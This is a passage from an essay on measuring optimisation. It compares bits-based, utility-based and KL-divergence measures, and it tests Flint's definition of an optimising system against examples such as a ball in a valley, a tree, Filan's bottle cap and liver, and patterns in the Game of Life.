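Having information doesn't guarantee good control, though. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of information about the string but never matches it. That player removes no entropy and does worse than someone guessing blind.

### How much can one observed bit unlock?

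*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* connects Touchette and Lloyd's limit to John Wentworth's question of how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. The answer depends on what we compare and what we measure, although the limit might seem to imply that it is one.

Suppose a player who fails to match now gets a random string other than 00000. The computer picks between two strings with equal probability, so the starting entropy is one bit. A player who sees which string it picked always matches and reduces the entropy to zero. A player who can't see it matches half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.48 bits. For this starting distribution, observing one bit therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.48 bits. The limit still holds, because its open-loop term covers all starting distributions. If the computer always picks the same string, a player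 who sees nothing can match it every time, so ΔH_open is zero and the player who sees one bit removes no more than one bit.

Wentworth instead imagined giving an agent a randomly chosen goal and asked how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. By this measure, an agent that can bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes on request has ten bits of optimisation. He conjectured that observing n bits could add at most n bits of optimisation.

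The conjecture is false. Suppose a machine displays any million-bit message a sender chooses if the sender also enters the correct 50-bit password, and displays 0 otherwise. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per attempt. If the sender has observed the password, they can choose among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages, so 50 bits of observation allow a million bits of optimisation.

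Entropy would not measure this gain. The display almost always reads 0 with a wrong password, so there is hardly any uncertainty to remove. The password gives the sender control over which outcome occurs.

A single bit can have a large effect too. Suppose a machine passes on a long binary number only if its last digit matches a hidden bit, and displays 0 otherwise. A sender who knows the hidden bit gets every message through instead of about half, so learning one bit roughly doubles the amount of optimisation. In the password case, 50 bits multiplied it by about 2⁵⁰, which is also a doubling per bit. But doubling can't be the general rule, because observing a single bit takes the controller of the switch from zero bits of optimisation to one, and doubling zero would leave it at zero.

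One participant in the discussion of the conjecture objected that locks are artificial, and that if the world worked like one, a short formula could produce enormous results, as in magic. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, takes few bits and has had enormous results. The next reply, which seems right, was that this is knowledge of the laws by which the system changes, not of its state. Touchette and Lloyd's limit counts only information about the state and takes the laws as given. A chemist who learns of a better catalyst may therefore achieve far more without knowing any more about the state.

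### From entropy to goals

The limit applies to entropy, not ranks. Suppose a controller of the toy system can only rearrange the sixteen states, so that ΔH_open is zero. The controller needs at least two bits of information about the starting state to bring eight equally likely states into a target region of two, because doing so reduces the entropy from 3 bits to at most 1. The rule that moves states 9 to 16 up by eight ranks does 1.71 bits of work on average but requires no information about the starting state, because the same rearrangement works for all eight. The limit therefore sets a minimum on the information a controller needs to reach a narrow target, but not on the information it needs to improve the state.

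In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail proved a related result that includes a goal, represented as a distribution that describes how often each outcome should occur. The result replaces entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If an agent brings outcomes closer to the goal than an agent without information about the environment could, its actions must share information with the environment. The minimum amount of shared information is roughly the size of the improvement, minus a correction term that is zero when the agent meets the goal exactly. The fellow reports substantial help from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the proofs.

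One of the fellow's examples shows what the goal adds. An agent succeeds only if it goes out equipped for the weather, and there is a 50% chance of rain. It can take an umbrella, leave it or stay at home. Without checking the weather, it can succeed at most half the time. To succeed every time, it needs one bit of information, which is the figure the new result gives.

Touchette and Lloyd's limit gives no minimum here on the information the successful agent used. An agent that always stays at home also makes the outcome certain, because it always fails. ΔH_open is therefore as large as the entropy reduction of an agent that always succeeds, so comparing the two does not show that the successful agent looked at the weather.

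## Measuring optimisation when the size of an improvement matters

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely without an optimisation process, and the process reaches the second best. Yudkowsky's measure gives this log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good. The measure uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so the figure is the same whether the second best is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. If a patient could recover fully, recover with a slight limp or die, recovering with a limp is close to complete success. If the middle outcome is instead a few more hours of life, reaching it is close to failure.

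Measuring optimisation in bits ignores how much better one outcome is than another, and in 2012 Altair thought this was a real loss. His *Mathematical measures of optimization power* compares two processes that reach equally good outcomes, with the same probability of something better, so both get the same number of bits. The first missed only slightly better outcomes, while the second missed some that were enormously better. If the outcomes worse than the one the second process reached were made much worse still, it would seem to deserve extra credit for avoiding them, but its number of bits would not change.

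### The zero and scale of a utility function

To include the size of an improvement, we need a utility function. The standard justification for using one is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it maximises the average of some utility function.

We assign utilities to outcomes using an agent's preferences about gambles. Suppose an agent has no preference between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. If we give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 4, the middling one must have a utility of 3. If we use 100 and 140 instead, it must have 130. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The preferences fix only the middling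 outcome's relative position, three quarters of the way from the worst to the best.

A measure of optimisation should therefore stay the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number. Altair's 2012 attempt failed this test. He divided the rate at which expected utility rises by the size of the expected utility, so that steady optimisation would mean exponential growth. For a single step, a rise from 2 to 3 would count as 0.5. If we add 100 to every utility, the same rise, now from 102 to 103, counts as about 0.01. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which a process has no resources left and can do nothing, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides no such zero. A commenter proposed dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. This measure needs no natural zero,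 and it stays the same when we add a constant to the utilities or multiply them by a positive number.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility. It then takes the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and converts this fraction to bits by taking its negative base-2 logarithm. If outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely under the baseline, the best contributes 4/7 of the expected utility, so reaching it counts as log₂(7/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

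Suppose we add to the list an outcome worth −1,000 that never occurs. Measured from that outcome, the three possible outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004. The best contributes about a third of the total, so reaching it counts as 1.58 bits. By the essay's own formula, an imaginary disaster raises the score towards Yudkowsky's figure, although the essay claims it can push the score as low as we like. The essay is still right that an impossible outcome should not affect the score. Measuring from the default outcome instead of the worst, as a reader suggested, would make the formula divide by zero, because the baseline's expected gain over itself is zero.

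### A worse gamble with more bits

Yudkowsky's measure can give a higher score to a process with lower expected utility. The same three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, each have a baseline probability of 1/3, so reaching them counts as 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. If one process always gets 3 and another has an even chance of 0 or 4, the first has the higher expected utility (3 against 2), but the second averages more bits (0.79 against 0.58).

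| Process | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |

The two columns rank the rows in opposite orders. The gamble does worse than chance but gets the most bits, because going from 3 to 4 adds a whole bit, while going from 0 to 3 adds only 0.58 despite being three times as large an improvement. Armstrong's gambles showed that bits ignore the size of the prizes, and here that results in the worst process being ranked first.

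The measure can also jump when an outcome's value changes only slightly. A process that always gets an outcome worth 3 still scores 0.58 bits if the worst outcome rises in value from 0 to 2.99. If the worst outcome reaches 3, all three outcomes are at least as good as the one the process gets, and its score drops to zero.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Matt MacDermott, who had written *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, returned to the problem in August 2023 with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. They wanted a measure that depends on three things: the baseline distribution, the distribution of outcomes that the process achieves, and the utility function. They set out six formal conditions for it:

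- Small changes in any of the three cause only small changes in the measure.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- If the process leaves expected utility at its baseline level, the measure is zero.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher measure.
- If a coin flip decides which of two processes runs, the measure for the whole arrangement is the average of their two measures, and the same rule holds for any other odds.

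The last condition means that each outcome has its own score and a process's measure is the average of these scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted this because information theory works the same way. Each message carries some amount of information, and entropy is the average amount. They added a seventh, informal condition that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should give insights that are hard to get by thinking about utility directly, and an imaginary disaster should not change it.

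Their Proposition 1 says that a measure meets the six formal conditions only if it is the expected value of some rescaled version of the utility function, with its zero set so that the baseline averages zero. In other words, it must have the form

(expected utility achieved − expected utility under the baseline) / scale.

The scale is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on what the process achieved. It could be the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which is 4 in the example. With this scale, always getting 3 scores 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08.

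The main step of the proof combines the last two conditions. The sixth makes a process's measure the average of its outcomes' scores, and the fifth requires these averages to rank every gamble as expected utility does. In the example, 3 for certain has the same expected utility as a 3/4 chance of 4 and a 1/4 chance of 0. The gamble must score more than a certain 3 if the chance of 4 is slightly higher, and less if it is slightly lower. At exactly 3/4 the scores must be equal, so the score of 3 lies three quarters of the way from the score of 0 to the score of 4. The same argument applies to any other outcome. The scores are therefore the utilities with a different zero and scale, and the fourth condition determines the zero.

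The conditions conflict for an agent that values all outcomes equally, so we have to exclude this case. We can divide every utility by a larger and larger number without changing the measure, but if the utilities reach zero, the fourth condition makes the measure drop suddenly to zero, which violates the first condition.

### What the proposition leaves open

Proposition 1 describes the measures that meet the six conditions, but it does not show that a useful measure is impossible. Whether any of these measures is interesting is a matter of judgement. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the proposition "moderately strong evidence" that none is, but accept that a scale that depends on the baseline in a subtler way might work well.

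A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested two scales of this kind. For weak optimisers, which only shift the odds, the scale is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. For strong optimisers, it is the gap between the baseline's expected utility and the highest possible utility. On the second scale, the baseline scores 0, the best outcome scores 1, and always getting 3 scores 0.4. An impossible disaster does not affect either scale, though it would change the difference between best and worst. But the standard deviation is zero if the baseline is certain of its outcome, and the gap is zero if the baseline already guarantees the best one. The commenter thought that anyone who wants to include utility should stop measuring optimisation in bits.

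The proposition also covers only a single change from a baseline to a result. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought sequences of changes were a more promising subject. For example, one might require the measures of two successive changes to add up to the measure of the combined change. Dividing by the difference between best and worst meets this requirement, because the gains add up and the scale stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation generally does not, because the second change starts from a different baseline.

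One reader questioned the conditions, arguing that a menial job may bring in more money than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the robbery could well take more optimisation. The reply was that the objection is reasonable if the measure is about difficulty, but that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. The fifth condition is based on the aim of crediting only useful optimisation, so someone who wants to know what a system is capable of has good reason to reject it.

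### Garrabrant's smallest disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that satisfies every condition except the sixth. It is based on disturbance, which is how far a process moves the probabilities from the baseline, for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the process achieves. If a process changes a great deal for a small improvement, only the disturbance needed for that improvement counts.

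Disturbance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the baseline. For each outcome, we take the base-two logarithm of its baseline probability divided by its new probability. We then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its baseline probability. Suppose there are two outcomes with even odds, and a process raises the chance of the better one to 0.9. The disturbance is

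0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 ≈ 0.74 bits.

No smaller disturbance achieves the same expected utility, so this is also the amount of optimisation. If the process makes the better outcome certain, the last term becomes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0), which is infinite.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible. One option is to swap the two distributions in the formula, dividing new probabilities by old ones and weighting by the new ones. The results are very different for reliable processes:

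| Chance of the better outcome | Garrabrant's measure | With the distributions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.13 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.74 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.999 | 3.98 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 1 | infinite | 1 bit |

With the original formula, the score of a very reliable process depends mostly on our estimate of how often it fails. Reducing failures from one in a hundred to one in a thousand adds 1.65 bits, although it hardly changes the expected utility. The swapped version seems to avoid this problem, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's measure for a process that always reaches the best outcome.

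The table also shows why the sixth condition fails. If a coin flip decides between leaving the chance of the better outcome at 0.5 and raising it to 0.9, the overall chance is 0.7. The average of the two scores is 0.37 bits, but the score for 0.7 is 0.13 bits. Garrabrant's measure therefore applies to a process's whole distribution of outcomes, not to a single outcome.

In the example with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, always getting 3 is an enormous disturbance because it rules out two outcomes that the baseline allows. But a much smaller disturbance also gives an expected utility of 3. If we leave the chance of 3 at 1/3, cut the chance of 0 to 1/6 and raise the chance of 4 to 1/2, the disturbance is only 0.14 bits, so always getting 3 scores 0.14.

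A process that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to its baseline level. For the gamble between 0 and 4, raising the probability of 4 from 1/2 to 7/12 would do this, so the gamble scores −0.02 bits. Garrabrant's measure thus ranks the two processes correctly, but it does not reflect how much is at stake. With two outcomes and even baseline odds, a 0.9 chance of the better one scores 0.74 bits whether the difference between them is a penny or a life.

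### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also connects utility to bits, using the length of descriptions. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common states and long ones to rare states, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter e and four symbols for q. If a model gives a state a probability of p, the best code for that model describes it in log₂(1/p) bits. Wentworth chooses a model that gives desirable states a high probability, even if they are rare in reality. For someone who wants a house, the model gives a finished house a higher probability than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

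To build such a model from a utility function u, we give each state x the probability

P(x) = 2^(α × u(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the description of x is then log₂ Z − α × u(x). Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by α bits, so the process with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest average description.

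With utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and α set to 1, the numerators are 1, 8 and 16, and Z is 25. The descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Always getting 3 takes 1.64 bits, and the gamble takes 2.64 bits on average. This one-bit difference matches the one-unit difference in expected utility.

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying the utilities does. If we write the same preferences as 0, 30 and 40, the difference becomes ten bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is exact but not useful for measuring optimisation, because its bits are just units of utility.

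Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, give the same construction with the same free constant, whose inverse they call a temperature. They derive the link between utility and probability from three requirements: rewards are real numbers, rewards add up, and more probable events are more desirable. Adding up means, for example, that the reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for a croissant given the coffee. Only a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability meets all three requirements. The third is strong because it treats whatever a system tends to bring about as what it prefers.

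A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that large gains in utility need not shrink the space of possible states much. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states, and someone likes a random three quarters of them and hates the rest. Ensuring that the world is in a state they like reduces the space from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth replied that the reduction should be small, because such a large target takes little optimisation to hit. He added that compression gives a meaning to "large" and "small" changes, which utility does not.

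That reply works for the shrinking of the space but not for his description lengths. If the liked states have a utility of 1 and the hated ones 0, expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1 and the average description gets shorter by α/4 bits. This is 0.25 bits if α is 1 and 25 bits if α is 100, and the preferences do not determine which value of α to use.

A system's behaviour might instead determine the scale of its utilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems choose better options more often, but not always. The scale of their utilities would then reflect how large a difference has to be before it affects their choices. MEG, the measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues, estimates such a scale when it fits β to a system's choices. But this scale describes the system, not how much better one outcome is than another.

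Wentworth's formula may be more useful for understanding goals than for measuring progress towards them. The average length of a description of the world's state under a model equals the entropy of that state plus the divergence between the world's actual distribution and the model. A utility maximiser can therefore be seen as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model. If the entropy is fixed, only the resemblance to the model matters.

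### Does optimisation need utilities at all?

By 2023 Altair had come to think that the size of an improvement does not matter for measuring optimisation. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimisation is only movement up an ordering. He says agents need utilities because they have to compare actions with uncertain results, and ranks alone are not enough for that.

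Neither natural selection nor gradient descent, the downhill method in Flint's square-root program, involves weighing gambles. In natural selection, mutations occur and some of the organisms that carry them die. Altair treats utility maximisation as one kind of optimisation, with extra structure.

MacDermott was not convinced that only agents can have utilities. He suggested that if a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, we could describe this with something like a utility function. He acknowledged that it is circular to infer utilities from a system's behaviour and then measure how well the system optimises them. Altair replied that he studies deterministic systems, which have a single trajectory, so no outcome happens more often than another.

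*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, an essay from May 2024, argues that this restriction hides the problem. It compares two agents. The first has an even chance of reaching the best state or the third best. The second reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The first agent is more likely to reach the best state, but the second is more likely to reach at least the second best, so comparing their chances rank by rank does not settle which is better. If the four states are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the second agent has the higher expected value, about 8.9 against 5.5. If they are worth 10, 1, 0.9 and 0, the first does, with about 5.5 against 1.

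Yudkowsky's measure gives an answer only because the baseline turns ranks into numbers. If the four states are equally likely, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If their baseline probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, from best to worst, the first agent's average falls to 0.87 bits, while the second's stays at 0.99. The second agent now scores higher, although the agents and the ranking of the states haven't changed.

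The essay concludes that comparing agents by their average bits amounts to treating bits as a reward to maximise. The same applies to the method in Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, which compares a trajectory with the average one. Because the average trajectory does not depend on which agent we choose, the best agent is still the one with the most expected bits at the chosen time. The essay therefore expresses doubt that a purely ordinal concept is of much use, since most real environments are uncertain.

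The criticism seems right about comparing agents whose outcomes are uncertain. It is a weaker objection to the definition itself, because we can say that a system moved up an ordering on a particular occasion without assigning numbers to the states. Distances in Yudkowsky's measure reflect how rare good outcomes are, not how much anyone values them, so there is no reason to expect them to match utilities.

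The essay's other objection concerns time and applies even without uncertainty. Suppose one agent takes the toy system through states 1, 8 and 8 on three successive days, while another keeps it in state 5. The first agent reaches the best state, but the second has the better final state and median. Averaging the ranks would treat the gaps between them as equal, but an ordering doesn't show how large the gaps are. Altair responds in a footnote that he would look only at the final state. If an agent values having experienced something earlier, its memory of the experience is part of that state and can affect the ranking. This answer requires the description of the state to include the agent's mind, and someone must still decide which moment counts as final.

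## Deciding whether a system counts as an optimiser

Every outcome has some number of bits, even that of an uncontrolled coin flip, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether an optimiser was at work. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint proposes a test based on how a system behaves when somebody interferes with it.

### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system, including the optimiser, that tends to evolve from any configuration in a broad basin towards a smaller target region, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

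When a computer minimises a function, Flint therefore takes the configurations to be arrangements of the computer's atoms, not values of the function's input. If we described only the input, we would leave out whatever is changing it.

The basin must be broad compared with the target region, but it always has an edge. For example, a ball that starts outside a valley rolls somewhere else, or doesn't roll at all. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth crossing the edge of its basin.

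The target region can contain many configurations. A ball in a valley with several hollows may stop in any of them, and a tree that loses some branches will have a different shape when fully grown.

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the condition about perturbations is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. This is correct if the basin includes every state a disturbance might produce. The condition is still a useful reminder, because someone listing the starting states for building a house may think of an empty site and forget a half-built house with a wall missing. The reviewer also pointed out that dynamical systems theory already calls such a target region an attractor, as Flint acknowledges.

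### Robustness, retargeting and the whole system

Flint measures a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can recover from and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if we move it to another street, but perhaps not if we change a few critical bits in its computer's memory. A ball in a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier across its path. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the ball alone as a weak optimising system and the ball with a capable robot as a much stronger one.

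The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since cutting one wire may disable it. Other small changes leave the robot working but give it a new target. If we reverse a sign in its code, it may carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can redirect it in this way. A ball without a robot is not retargetable, because no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case. To make it grow leaves of another shape, we would have to change the genes in all its cells at once.

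A reader of Flint's essay added that an agent is easier to retarget through its sensors than through the parts that carry out its decisions. We can make a thermostat keep a room warmer by turning up the dial or making its thermometer read too low, but damaging the heater just makes the thermostat fail.

Flint does not define an optimiser separately from its surroundings, because many systems have no clear division between the two. We can say which part does the optimising in the example of the robot and the ball, but not in the example of a tree. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors, but it is not part of the plot of ground where the tree grows. The tree's DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and the cell depends on water and energy that the whole tree collects. Flint compares asking which part does the optimising to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

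Flint agreed with a reader that looking for the part of a system that small changes can break is not a reliable way to find the optimiser. The reader's example was a well-built AI, which could survive a server failure or repair corrupted data and still be the part doing the optimising.

### Running the test on five systems

Flint's definition gives us a test. We name the system and its target, start the system from many different states, disturb it along the way and see where it ends up. We have to name the target first, because otherwise we could call any final state the target.

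A ball in a valley is the simplest case of an optimiser. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and does so again if we push it. It would no longer reach the bottom if we turned it into a cube, but a system doesn't have to withstand every disturbance to count as an optimiser.

A satellite without thrusters doesn't count as an optimiser if the target is a particular orbit, because a small push puts it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return. Moving billiard balls don't count either, because nudging one changes the later collisions and can leave all the balls in very different positions.

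Flint imagines a sealed region 100 metres across with soil, air and one tree. Most arrangements of the atoms in it would be a uniform gas, so those that contain a full-grown tree are a tiny target. The system reaches this target from a seed or a sapling, and still reaches it after we move some soil or cut off a branch. Flint expects the tree to grow a new trunk even if we cut it down at the base.

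If we overwrite the current guess while the square-root program is running, the next steps usually correct it. Very large guesses never settle, though Flint says that any starting guess will do. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, the other root, and a guess of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. The program is also sensitive to changes in its other variables. If we change the step size from one thousandth to 1, a guess of 1 becomes 5 and then −455. The program therefore passes the test only when the disturbance is to the guess itself and the new guess is moderate.

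Flint imagines builders working on a house in a closed chamber with food, beds, power, materials, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. If we remove a wall during the night, they put it back the next day. The house won't get finished if we destroy the materials or kill the builders.

| System and target | Different starting states | Disturbance on the way | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
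| Ball at the bottom of a valley | Reaches it from anywhere in the valley | Rolls back after a push | Yes |
| Satellite in a planned orbit | Stays in whichever orbit it starts in | Does not return | No |
| Full-grown tree | Grows from a seed or a sapling | Regrows after cutting | Yes |
| Program at a square root of two | Works from most moderate guesses | Corrects a changed guess | Yes |
| Builders and a finished house | Can start from many arrangements of materials | Replace a missing wall | Yes |

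The test works poorly for programs that find an answer in one step. To minimise 3x² − 12x + 5, a program can set the slope, 6x − 12, equal to zero and calculate x = 2. If we change one of its numbers halfway through, it gives the wrong answer, and nothing corrects the mistake. A reader asked why this should not count as optimisation, and Flint called the case fascinating. It seems to be a gap in his definition. Whatever number is in the output cell at the start, the program replaces it with the best one, so it carries out the kind of mapping DragonGod describes.

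### Filan's bottle cap

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples to a common type of definition, which says that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan worried that programmers might unknowingly train a neural network that does optimisation, so he wanted a definition they could check against the network's algorithm before running it.

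His first counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. Suppose the water has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying in an open bottle for a year. If we use the open bottle as the baseline, the capped bottle scores ten bits, although the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in.

Filan did not think this case refuted Yudkowsky. Under Yudkowsky's test, we do not attribute a goal to a system when a simpler description will do, and "a rigid object of this shape" is simpler. But Filan was uneasy about relying on that reply, because he thought some systems should count as optimisers even though they pursue a goal imperfectly, in complicated ways that we can predict from their source code.

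The work formula also excludes the cap, because the water is inside the bottle at the start and at the end, so the work is zero. Flint excludes the cap for a similar reason. His basin and target region are both the set of arrangements with all the water inside, so the system does not move into a smaller region. If we move a molecule outside, the cap does not bring it back.

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that Flint had chosen this basin arbitrarily and could instead have included arrangements with water molecules anywhere in a sealed room. An ordinary cap would still fail the test, but a cap that let molecules in and never out would gradually collect them all and pass. On this view, a system's behaviour determines whether it counts as an optimiser, regardless of Flint's choice of basin. The objection seems right, and it strengthens the case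 for excluding the ordinary cap.

Another reader described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which stops trying once somebody disturbs the set. If we describe only the chess set, the basin and the target are the same, so Flint's definition excludes this AI just as it excludes the cap. The definition includes the AI if we also describe the threats, because the system then goes from many states in which someone is about to knock the table to a state in which the pieces are still in place.

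But an ordinary bottle cap also withstands some knocks, so the difference is again one of degree. A commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, which would stay on the bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary one, including when people were trying to remove it. Someone replied that this comparison requires a way to count and weight circumstances, since boulders outlast people in many of them.

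### Filan's liver

Filan's second counterexample is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver therefore passes both comparisons, with a missing liver and with a liver that behaves differently, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. The reply about simpler descriptions is weaker here, because a full description of what a liver does is long and complicated. Measuring work does not help either, because the balance does rise and would not have risen without the liver.

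Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether a fuel pump is what makes a car move. Filan answers that a liver clearly is an optimiser, since it reliably keeps the body in balance. His question was whether it optimises income. Flint doesn't settle that, because he rejects all questions about parts.

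A commenter on Filan's essay suggested that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect its sensing to its actions so that some quantity tends to rise. The bottle cap senses nothing, and the liver senses the blood but not the bank account. This criterion seems the most useful of the replies, and we can check whether a system meets it by disturbing the quantity in question. If half the money disappears, the person may work longer hours, but the liver carries on as before. The liver does respond when blood sugar changes.

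Other commenters pointed out that both objects are products of optimisation, since an engineer designed the cap and evolution shaped the liver. They suggested counting a system as downstream of an optimiser if it greatly raises the value of some objective. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns, because no hotels would exist without the crust.

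A reader of Flint's essay proposed a way to apply the idea to parts of a system: an object solves a task if adding it to an environment produces an optimising system for that task. This would be convenient for AI, because we could ask what happens when we add a program to an office. But it brings back Filan's problem, since giving a working liver to someone who lacks one also produces a system that tends to make money. The reader noticed a similar difficulty with accounting software, which forms an optimising system for correct accounts when an accountant uses it. He suggested requiring that the system still work when the human's behaviour changes.

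### Simple attractors and the size of the target

Flint's definition includes many things that few people would call optimisers. A metal bar settles to a uniform temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, and does so again if we warm one spot. When asked, Flint accepted that adding a large black hole to a galaxy would create a system that optimises for a large black hole.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* also accepts this consequence. It says that attractors are optimisers but that the more interesting optimisers are agents. By this standard, the pinball that always ends in the hole and a chess champion are both optimisers, and they differ in what else they can do.

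The reviewer who called the perturbation condition redundant thought this made the definition too broad for discussing AI risk. On this definition, a pandemic and runaway global warming would also be "optimisation risks", although they need very different remedies. The reviewer thought the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. That is a good reason to study agents separately, but it doesn't show that bacteria and black holes fail Flint's test.

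A more serious criticism is that Flint gives no standard for how small the target must be. He uses size to exclude the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum disorder. Almost all its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target region is nearly as large as the basin, and he calls the universe at most an extremely weak optimising system. The Johns Hopkins researcher concluded the opposite, that a system which brings nearly everything into its target must be a strong optimiser. Flint's answer fits better with measuring optimisation in bits, because narrowing sixteen equally likely states to fifteen is a reduction of only 0.09 bits, however reliably a process does it.

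Measuring optimisation in bits doesn't give a cut-off for calling a system an optimiser, and the number depends on how we describe the states. A reader argued that people applying the definition are mostly judging whether a target forms a natural class, and that this judgement depends on what they have seen before. For example, "the ball is at the bottom" sounds like a target, while "the billiard balls are in one of these 40 arrangements" does not, even if the second region is smaller.

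Some goals have no target region. For example, a driver who wants to go as fast as possible will always prefer a higher speed. Several readers therefore suggested replacing the target with an ordering and checking whether the system robustly tends to move up it. Flint was wary because every system moves up some ordering, but he came to think this could work if we also measured how narrowly the system's behaviour is constrained. A rock that sits in a box whatever happens would then score zero.

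The size of a disturbance is just as hard to define. Pressing a powerful AI's off switch is a tiny physical change that ends the optimisation completely, whereas the metal bar still conducts heat if we cut a piece off. If we measure disturbances by physical size, the bar is more robust than the AI. One critic argued that we can't measure disturbances sensibly unless we already know which part of the system is doing the optimising, which is the question Flint wanted to avoid. The critic would rather define optimisation by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal, though he admitted that his first attempt at a definition excluded evolution.

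### Tests in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* tries to define robustness and retargeting precisely in a very simple world, Conway's Game of Life. This world is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

The essay matches patterns in this world to Flint's examples. A block is a two-by-two square of live cells that stays as it is, like the bottle cap. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally, like the satellite, and it does not return to its path after a collision. An eater is a pattern that can absorb certain gliders and then return to its original form, like the ball. Of these three, the essay counts only the eater as an optimising system.

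In the essay, a pattern is robust for a property if the board reaches that property from every set of surroundings in some chosen collection. For example, an eater is robust for "nothing on the board except the eater" if the collection contains only boards with gliders coming towards it. The definition doesn't need a separate step for disturbing the pattern midway, because the surroundings can include a glider that will hit it a thousand steps later. This supports the reviewer's point that disturbances are covered if we describe enough starting states.

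The results depend heavily on which disturbances we choose. Readers pointed out that an eater absorbs only gliders on certain paths. A block repairs itself if we delete any one of its four cells, but adding live cells next to it can destroy it. If we consider only these deletions, all five starting patterns (the block and its four damaged versions) end as the block, so it passes the test it was supposed to fail.

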